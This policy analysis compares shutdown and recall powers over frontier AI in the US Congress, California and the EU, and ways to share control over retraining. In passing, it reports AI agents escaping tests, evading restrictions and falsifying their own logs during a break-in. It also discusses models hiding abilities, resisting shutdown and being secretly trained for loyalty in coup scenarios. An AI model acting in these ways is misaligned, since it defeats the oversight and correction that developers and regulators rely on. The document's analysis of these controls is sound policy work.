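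The emergency clause lets the Secretary order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident. Such actions "may include" the four listed ones, so a Secretary could argue that the clause also covers an order to retrain a model, even though retraining is not on the list. That would give the government a say in how the model behaves as well as whether it runs.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

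- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interferes with it.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, an intention or an action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

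Only one of the four requires a minimum amount of harm. Under a literal reading, an agent that hid a trivial mistake from its monitoring software would qualify. The main protection against overreaction would then be the requirement that the order be proportionate.

In another respect the power is narrow, because the incident must already have happened. A Secretary who had good evidence that a model was about to help somebody release a pathogen would have to wait, unless the model had also misbehaved in one of the other ways. The jailbreak that worried the government in June would probably not have qualified either, since nobody has reported deaths or large losses from it. The bill would not change the Commerce Secretary's export powers, so a future administration could still send a letter like Lutnick's in cases the law did not cover.

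The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary (currently Lutnick) and the director of national intelligence (currently Jay Clayton, who also heads the Super Intelligence Force), but does not need their agreement. The President can dismiss all the officials involved, including CISA's director, so the consultation gives the Secretary more information but does little to make the decision independent of the President.

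### Challenges and penalties

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance, inspecting the premises if necessary. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails, so a company could lose without being given a reason.

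The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary first, and the court could presumably suspend an order under its ordinary powers. In the Pentagon case, though, the same court refused in April to suspend the designation of Anthropic and did not decide the case until late September. A company without its main product for that long might not get its customers back even if it won.

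Breaking the general rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and breaking the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The department must first give notice and hold a hearing, and it does not count small violations that the company corrects within 30 days.

These sums are small for the largest developers. If one model brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue of roughly $184 million a day, or about $37 million, paying the maximum penalty would cost less than withdrawing the model. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and executives who defied a court's order could be held in contempt. The threat of a lawsuit is likely to matter more to a determined company than the penalty.

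### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would have counted

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the break-in as support for mandatory shutdown controls. The break-in is therefore a fair test of the bill, which performs rather poorly on it.

PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI would probably have been a covered company because of the models it sold. Its duties might also have extended to the unreleased model, though this is less clear. A company is covered only if it offers "such technology" to others, and OpenAI was not offering this model. But a covered company's duties extend to any "covered technology of such covered entity", which could include an unreleased model that cost enough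 to develop.

The agents' behaviour fits the bill's list of incidents well. They pursued a goal OpenAI had not intended, got around its restrictions and falsified their own logs. But the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was running a structured test of hacking ability.

The break-in would probably not have counted under the bill, though the government could argue that the test had ended by the time of the attack. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments. Public descriptions of the bill also favour the narrow reading. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes a power to act when a deployed model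 causes catastrophic harm, and *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, refers to a "deployed system".

Even on the broader reading, an order would have come too late to prevent the attack, because OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the department after realising its own models were responsible. An order could only have stopped the company from resuming such tests.

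A good reason to exclude testing is that developers need to provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory to learn how to prevent it, and they might do less of this if each success could bring a shutdown order. Congress could keep that protection and still cover future break-ins by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the controlled environment.

### Kennedy's emergency button and the state of the bills

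In September John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. The company that develops the model, not the government, would decide when to use it.

Leaving the decision to the company removes the risk that an official will switch off its model for political reasons. But the person who decides works for a business that would lose money from a shutdown, and its managers or directors can dismiss them. Kennedy's bill would have made no difference on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders already had the means to halt the evaluation but chose not to.

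On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul thought the requirement was too open-ended and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions. He suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay. Paul's objection blocked the request for unanimous consent but did not defeat the bill.

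In the Senate, Bernie Sanders had also proposed banning superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. The day before Kennedy planned to introduce his bill, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of these bills to advance.

H.R. 9917 has made little more progress. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists eleven co-sponsors up to 5 October, nine Democrats and two Republicans, and no recorded vote. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. They may find a new ally in Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's main AI safety laws, who has won a seat in the next House and promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

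### California's path from a shutdown duty to a shutdown power

In 2024 California's legislature passed Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a model. They would also have needed an outside audit every year from 2026, according to LegiPlex's summary. Because the shutdown duty began before training, it would have applied to unreleased models like the one in the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill gave no state official an emergency power to order a shutdown.

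Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after several of the largest developers fought it. In his veto message, which the California State Assembly quotes in its analysis of a later bill, he accepted that "safety protocols must be adopted" but asked for a solution based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Mehta Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, compare his next step, a working group, to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They were mainly concerned about a different part of the bill, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties or very large losses.

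The compromise was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but it does not require a kill switch. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. This covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Developers would probably not have to report a break-in that stole credentials and private code but hurt nobody.

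Newsom changed his position after the summer's break-ins. On 18 September 2026 he gave California's Government Operations Agency and Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. He asked how the state could require a kill switch, place outside evaluators in AI companies, verify the companies' safety plans independently and widen incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". According to CalMatters, the bill he vetoed had included some of these measures.

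The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes further than a kill switch that companies control themselves. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, who had earlier spoken with Anthropic about the design of its trust. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how the proposed power would work:

1. The state needs "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.
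2. The order takes effect at once. The developer can challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime.
3. Officials must use the least restrictive measure that is enough to remove the threat.
4. They must lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger has passed.
5. The Office of Emergency Services then investigates what happened and updates the state's safety guidance.

According to CalMatters, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. If so, California might not have been able to use it in July, because OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it understood what they were doing. The report's proposals would also shorten the deadline for notifying the state of critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, so California would at least have heard sooner. Large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models,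 whereas H.R. 9917 requires only that they maintain the ability and provides for a compliance check after an order.

Much of the evidence for an order would come from independent verification organisations, private auditors that would test models throughout their development and give state regulators their unredacted findings. Developers might choose and pay these auditors. Rif Saurous of the testing nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself. It also recommends that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, which would give auditors more to fear from the state than from a dissatisfied client.

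The report has no legal force unless the legislature acts on it, and the legislature can take up new bills from 7 December. Newsom is about to leave office, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's work on issues such as independent evaluation, but CalMatters does not report his view of the shutdown power.

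### Who would sign California's order

Accounts of the report refer only to "the state" or "state officials", so the legislature would have to choose who signs a shutdown order. This choice matters more than most other details because it determines who can dismiss the signer.

The director of the Office of Emergency Services is the most likely candidate, since the office already receives incident reports and would run the inquiry after an order. The office is part of the Governor's Office (California Governor's Office, 2026). Another possibility is the Secretary of Government Operations, Nick Maduros, whose agency prepared the report. Because the governor appoints both officials and can dismiss them at will, either choice would in practice give the governor the final say. Voters could remove the governor at the next election or in a recall, a special vote like the one California held in 2021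 on whether to remove Newsom.

The legislature could instead give the power to the attorney general, whom voters elect separately and the governor cannot dismiss. Rob Bonta, the current attorney general, sued OpenAI over its agents' cyber-attacks the same week the report came out. His office has lawyers and staff who are used to dealing with AI companies, but it has far less experience with emergencies. An attorney general who is already suing a company might also seem biased when deciding whether to stop its models.

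A third option is a commissioner who serves a fixed term and can be removed only for cause, an arrangement *Slaughter* leaves open to the states. This would be the strongest design if the legislature wanted someone who would stop a model against the wishes of both the President and the governor. But voters would have nobody to punish for a mistaken order until the term ended.

The table compares the two proposals that would let a government order a stop.

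| | H.R. 9917 | California's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | For the legislature to decide |
| Who can dismiss that person | The President, at will | The governor, if the head of a state agency signs |
| Evidence | An incident has already occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| Limit on the measure | Proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive that removes the threat |
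| End of the order | No rule | When the imminent danger has passed |
| First independent review | D.C. Circuit, after the order takes effect | A court, after the order takes effect |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 48 hours |

Klaassen and Frazier criticized kill-switch proposals in October, amid strong public pressure. They cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Their complaint that lawmakers leave unclear who would act, what they could do and when is only partly fair to H.R. 9917, which names an official and lists the measures and triggers. They are right that the triggers are unclear, because a "goal" that nobody intended could mean almost anything an agent does wrong. California's plan, which came out a month after their article, better defines when a stop is justified but still does not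 specify who decides.

### Whether Congress could block a state power

Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law displaces conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. AI companies generally prefer one national rule to fifty different ones, and the Trump administration has treated burdensome regulation as an obstacle in its race with China.

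In 2025 Senate Republicans tried to suspend state AI laws for ten years. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then shortened the proposed suspension to five years and added exceptions, including one for laws that protect children. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) said the new wording "fixes nothing", and the Senate soon voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision. President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI framework that December, and the White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states have nevertheless continued to pass AI laws.

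A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would let state attorneys general seek penalties against AI companies. But the federal government could freeze and override a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A federal official could then take over a case and pursue it less vigorously. If Congress applied the same arrangement to shutdown orders, a president could use it to keep a model running after a state had ordered it shut down. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, supports the draft and its limits on states while also co-sponsoring H.R. 9917, the federal off-switch bill.

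The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would regulate the most advanced models before their public release. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer and include risk-management plans and continuing assessments. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says the bill would create a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Those subjects do not include emergency shutdown, and they overlap heavily with SB 53 and much of the November report.

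The effect on California would therefore depend on which state rules the final law displaced. If it displaced all state rules on frontier models, California would lose the shutdown power. If it displaced only state rules on transparency, auditing and reporting, California could keep the power but might lose the 48-hour reports and auditors' findings that officials would use to decide when to order a shutdown. If officials had to rely on news reports to learn of a danger, they would seldom act in time.

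H.R. 9917 would coexist more easily with a state power. It expressly overrides only state public-records laws, by barring their use to obtain the confidential information that companies give the department. A company that received stop orders from both governments could obey both. The bill does not let the Secretary order a company to keep a model running against a state's wishes.

The best argument for preemption is that a state shutdown order could affect people who have no vote on the officials responsible. Anthropic and OpenAI would find it hard to stop a dangerous model only in California, so an order there could in practice withdraw it from the whole country, including from Texans, who cannot vote for California's governor. On the other side, Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect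 people's safety. Newsom made a similar point in his 2024 veto letter, writing that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. This defence of state powers is convincing as long as there is no federal shutdown law. Such a law would weaken it but not eliminate it, because only a state official could then order a stop that the President opposed.

### Objections to a statutory power

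The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* identifies the most obvious problem with H.R. 9917, that the Trump administration would decide when to use the shutdown powers. Judge Lin's finding that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic gives this objection some support.

Supporters can reply that the administration already has such a power and uses it without clear standards. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's view of the June order in those terms. In August, five Democratic senators complained about the government's unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). A list of triggers, a report to Congress and a route to court would improve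 on Lutnick's letter.

The reply would be stronger if the bill also required the government to use the new procedure instead of export controls when it wants to stop a model. As written, the bill adds a second power and leaves the first in place. It also gives nobody a way to challenge officials who refuse to stop a dangerous model, because it lets only a company that has received an order ask the D.C. Circuit for review.

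Another objection is that a kill switch may give false comfort. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which an AI changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators, then attacks air traffic control and the power grid. FindLaw raises the more immediate question of how anyone will know about dangerous abilities if models become good at concealing them. The bill treats both concealment and resistance to shutdown as grounds for an order, but an order is of little use if the company can no longer carry it out.

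This argument supports testing the shutdown switch, but it is a weak reason to go without one. If operators might be locked out of the ordinary controls, companies need a separate way to cut the power or the network, and they need to rehearse using it. California's proposal that developers demonstrate a shutdown is the better of the two on this point. The rehearsal would have to include a model that tries to prevent the shutdown, because success with a cooperative model is little evidence that the switch would work on one that resists.

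The headline's stronger claim, that a switch would itself cause the disaster, has some basis, because hackers who took over a shutdown mechanism could disable every service that relied on the model. But that risk already exists, since companies that host models can switch them off today. H.R. 9917 would not create a central government switch for hackers to attack. The bill would increase the risk only if companies added new controls and secured them badly.

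Disruption from a justified stop is a more ordinary and more likely worry. TechRepublic notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article by a law firm, says that the June order cut off British users without warning. Rand Paul's prescription software would probably fall outside H.R. 9917 because its maker would not earn $500 million from it, but would still fail if it depended on a model the Secretary had stopped.

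The sponsors' answer is the graduated measures. One of these, moving customers to an earlier version, would keep most services running, as Anthropic's older models did in June. However, the bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure only when writing the general rule. An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm that stopping the system would do. California's requirement to use the least restrictive measure comes closer to such a duty, which Congress could add to the emergency clause.

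Copies of a model outside the company's control are the hardest problem for any of these laws, because an order binds only the company that offers the model. H.R. 9917 requires the company to keep its own copy of the weights after a shutdown. This lets investigators study what went wrong and the company restore the model if the order was a mistake, but somebody could steal the copy.

The sponsors could reply that most people use the most capable commercial models through their developers' servers, where an order can shut off access. The bill also requires the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies release their weights, so a later rule might cover a large developer that publishes its models for download. Such a rule could stop further downloads but not recall the copies people already had.

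## The European Union: a power to restrict or recall models

The European Union had a shutdown power in force while Congress and California were still debating such powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. This is the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude. By early December the Commission had sent companies many questions, but there is no report that it had taken any model off the market.

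### From a question to a recall

Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems (EP Think Tank, 2026). A case can start with an anonymous tip from someone inside an AI company or a complaint from a business that builds on the model. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), members of the public also have a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of model developers.

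The Commission usually begins by asking for information under Article 91. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself under Article 92. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Before testing a model, the Commission must consult a board of representatives from the member states, but it does not need the board's consent.

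The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets testers ask for the model's weights and for every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the testers' activity. This rule is sensible because a developer that could watch the tests could prepare its model for them.

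Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer meet its basic duties on documentation and copyright. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may request measures to reduce it. It may also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the model. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding.

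The Act requires an evaluation before the milder safety measures but, oddly, not before a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires any such decision to be proportionate, so the Commission would still want test results if it had time to get them. The Act does not specify the milder measures, so they could probably include retraining.

A developer that ignores a request from the Commission to restrict or recall a model risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Three percent of a year's revenue is about eleven days of sales. If a developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a 3% fine would equal about 55 days of its European sales, so it might prefer to pay rather than accept a ban of several months. But the Commission could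 presumably fine it again, and few European banks or hospitals would keep using a model that its developer had been told to withdraw.

For models that were on the market before August 2025, the powers start only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. A restriction also applies only to the EU market. A developer could comply by blocking European customers, which is much easier than sorting customers by nationality, and continue serving everyone else. That would do little to protect a European power grid from a hacker elsewhere.

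### The developer's right to reply and the EU courts

A developer that faces a fine receives the Commission's preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them, in no more than 50 pages. It can see the evidence, although some confidential documents go only to its outside lawyers and experts. For other measures, the developer has at least ten working days to respond, under a rule from EU product-safety law that applies under the AI Act. In an urgent case the Commission may act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its own decision.

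The company has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. If the Commission has imposed a fine, the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase it. Their judges serve renewable six-year terms, and only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can remove one early.

These rights help a company that wants to keep its model running. Someone who thinks the Commission has wrongly left a dangerous model on the market has much less chance in court, because the Act says the Commission "may" act, and EU judges rarely force it to use a discretionary power. The American federal bill has the same imbalance.

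### The stop button in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act also requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that a person can oversee them and, where appropriate, bring them to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

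The organisation using the system operates this switch. For example, if a hospital's diagnostic software begins to give absurd results, a trained member of staff can stop it without asking the Commission or the manufacturer. The Act requires the hospital to ensure that person has the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not protect them from dismissal. They can stop only the hospital's own system, so if the fault is in the general-purpose model it is built on, every other customer's copy keeps running until the developer or the Commission acts.

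In July 2026 the EU postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports. The Commission could therefore recall a frontier model more than a year before recruitment software must have a stop button.

### Who decides, and who can dismiss them

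The AI Office carries out most of the work on these cases, but it is not an independent agency. The Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, defines it as "the Commission's function" of supervising AI. It is part of the Commission's digital department, which answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty. Legally, the decision belongs to the Commission as a whole, which has 27 commissioners, one from each member state. They decide by majority but can authorise one commissioner to act for them.

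The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. Commissioners serve five-year terms, and their own governments cannot dismiss them. But governments keep some influence, because a commissioner who wants a second term must be nominated again by their own government.

Commissioners have far less protection from their President, currently Ursula von der Leyen. A commissioner must resign if the President asks, even if she gives no reason. She can also move responsibility for AI to somebody else. In this respect Virkkunen is no safer than Lutnick was under Trump. But von der Leyen would find it harder to install a compliant successor, because the replacement must come from the same country and the member governments make the appointment in agreement with her. She would also need a majority of the college for any decision it had not delegated.

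The Court of Justice can retire a commissioner for serious misconduct or for no longer being fit for the job, at the request of the member governments or the Commission. This resembles American for-cause protection, but it gives commissioners little security, because the Commission President can remove them without cause. The European Parliament can dismiss only the whole Commission, by two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. Parliament is unlikely to do this over one AI model, so the threat would have little influence in a dispute about a recall.

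The Act requires national authorities, which check systems such as recruitment software, to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". It sets no comparable requirement for the AI Office, which could recall Claude and is part of a political executive. The EU's data-protection law restricts the grounds on which a government may dismiss the leaders of privacy regulators, but the Act does not give the leaders of these national authorities the same protection.

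One advantage of this arrangement is that the Commission is politically accountable for a mistaken recall, since Parliament approves it and can dismiss it. The college of commissioners is also hard for any single government to capture. But the Commission's aims of attracting AI investment and avoiding a trade war can conflict with enforcement. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants a guarantee of "operational independence" for the AI Office, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* This would help most when the office's technical staff want to stop a model and the commissioners want to wait.

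### How fast the Commission could act

If the Commission learned that a new model was helping people hack European hospitals, the ordinary steps would take far too long.

| Step | Minimum time in the rules | Experience by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | None; the Commission sets the deadline | Still assessing replies to questions sent in October |
| Evaluation | None; the Commission sets the deadline for access | Months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos |
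| Structured dialogue | None, and the Commission can skip it | No reported case |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Ten working days for the company to reply, unless urgent | No reported case |
| Interim measure | None | No reported case |
| Fine | 21 days for the company to reply | None reported under the AI Act |

The Commission's most relevant power in an emergency is the interim measure. Before opening formal proceedings, it may order urgent steps against a developer, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a "prima facie finding", meaning that on first examination the developer seems to have broken the Act. The rules would not prevent the Commission from doing this within a weekend.

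A model can be dangerous without being unlawful, so a developer that had followed every rule might argue that the Commission cannot use this power. In practice, though, developers of the most capable models have a broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and if a model were helping to attack hospitals, that would be fairly good evidence that its developer had breached this duty.

The interim power is also legally vulnerable. It appears in the Commission's own procedural regulation, which the Commission based on two provisions of the Act about evaluations and fines. Article 93 does not mention interim measures. A developer could argue before the General Court that the Commission had given itself an emergency power the legislature never granted. The Commission would probably answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that product-safety law already lets it act before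 a hearing. That answer is persuasive for restricting or withdrawing a model, but less so for measures that go further. The regulation also sets no expiry date for interim measures, whereas the EU's law on online platforms requires one.

Evaluation may be the least dependable step, because another government can obstruct it. The Commission's long wait to test Mythos followed the US export order of June, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. If American law forbids a developer to give foreigners access to a model, the developer cannot also comply with a Commission demand to test it. It could still comply with a recall, since an export control does not oblige a company to supply Europe. The Commission might then have to decide on a recall without having tested the model.

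### Models that are still in testing

This summer's break-ins happened during tests, and experts disagree about whether the Commission's powers cover testing. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Benifei and three other members of Parliament argue that this leaves Europeans "unprotected". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejects that reading and told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission also says that developers' safety duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement.

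Both sides may be partly right, because a duty to manage risks differs from a power to take a product off the market. A developer can fail to assess a risk long before it sells anything, and it makes sense to fine it for that. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act. But the power to withdraw a model is hard to apply to one that was never on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

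On this reading, the Commission could keep an unreleased model out of Europe but would struggle to halt a test in California. It could classify a halt to testing as a measure against systemic risk, but would first have to evaluate the model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators make clear which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed a safety problem. He also noted that a company can respond to a restriction by saying it has shut down the offending model and now uses a different one.

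### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

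In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said it plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the questions. The sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would put the Commission's view of the testing phase into practice.

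The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, when its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The reporting duty applied at the time but the power to fine did not, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish it for failing to report.

### Speed, staff and pressure from Washington

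Critics have some reason to expect slow enforcement. The EU has opened more than a dozen cases since 2023 under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, and fined three companies, and some cases have run for years, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission replies that its decisions have to hold up in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. That is a reasonable defence of slow fines, but not much comfort when a model is already doing damage. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects the AI Office to issue more corrective orders than large fines in its first year, which would at least be quicker.

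The office is small for the job. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that a Commission official counted 145 staff in July, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. AFP put the total at around 125 in October. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers tell it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems right for an emergency power, which needs staff who already know the model.

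Political pressure may be a harder problem to fix than staffing. After the EU fined Google €890 million in July under a competition law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". He cannot dismiss a commissioner, but he can threaten the EU with tariffs. An EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends so much on their technology. Regnier says the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and have already made developers hand over information, but he declined to give details. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be better evidence that the Commission is willing to confront American companies, though a recall would disrupt European customers far more than an investigation.

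European businesses that relied on a recalled model would have to switch to another, probably also American. Benifei wants Europe to develop its own chips, cloud services and a publicly funded AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. A competitive European model would make a recall by the Commission less disruptive, but Europe would need years to build one.

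## Proposals to divide control over shutdown and retraining

A shutdown order or a European recall is easy to notice, but a developer can usually retrain a model without telling its users. Some researchers want several people inside a company to share control over retraining. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators watch how they train and test their models. Anthropic has also written down whose orders Claude should accept. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, wants governments to be able to jointly halt AI development.

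### Why secret retraining can be worse than a wrongful shutdown

Suppose a tax authority uses a model to choose which companies to audit. If the developer's chief executive shuts the model down to punish the government, the authority notices within minutes. It can go back to older methods and go to court. If he instead has the model retrained to overlook his friends' companies, the authority carries on as usual. Those companies have no reason to complain, and their competitors don't know anything has changed. Wrong decisions accumulate until someone discovers the retraining, and restoring the old weights does not reverse them.

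The retrained model might also work for thousands of other customers and help to build its own replacement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributes the recent speed of AI progress mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A model with a hidden purpose could pass it on to its successor, and the company would then have two models to repair. A wrongful shutdown can still do more harm in the short run, for example at a hospital with no substitute for the model, but people there will know at once that something is wrong.

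A coup has usually needed the help of many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could seize power without these people if AI can do their jobs. A leader might make AI systems openly loyal to himself, somebody might train them to have a loyalty that others cannot detect, or a few people might keep the most capable systems for their own use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of the last of these, in which an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the company's next model and gradually turn it to their own ends.

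### Sharing control inside a company

Davidson and colleagues recommend that changes to a powerful model should need approval from several people. For example, one engineer might propose a change to the training data, a second person from another team would approve it, and the company's systems would not start the training until both had signed. This works well against a rogue engineer, but much less well against a chief executive who can replace both signatories. The second signature would be a stronger check if only the board or an outside body could dismiss the person who gives it.

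An honest approver can also miss a fault, since nobody can read all the data used to train a large model. As a company hands more of this work to AI, fewer employees will see each change.

Requiring several people to approve changes to a model can delay urgent repairs. A company could avoid most of the delay by having different rules for stopping a model and changing it. One person on duty could withdraw a model or return to a version that several people had already approved, while a new version would need every approver's signature. The person on duty could easily stop a model by mistake, but the stop would be easy to reverse, and nobody could give the model a new purpose alone.

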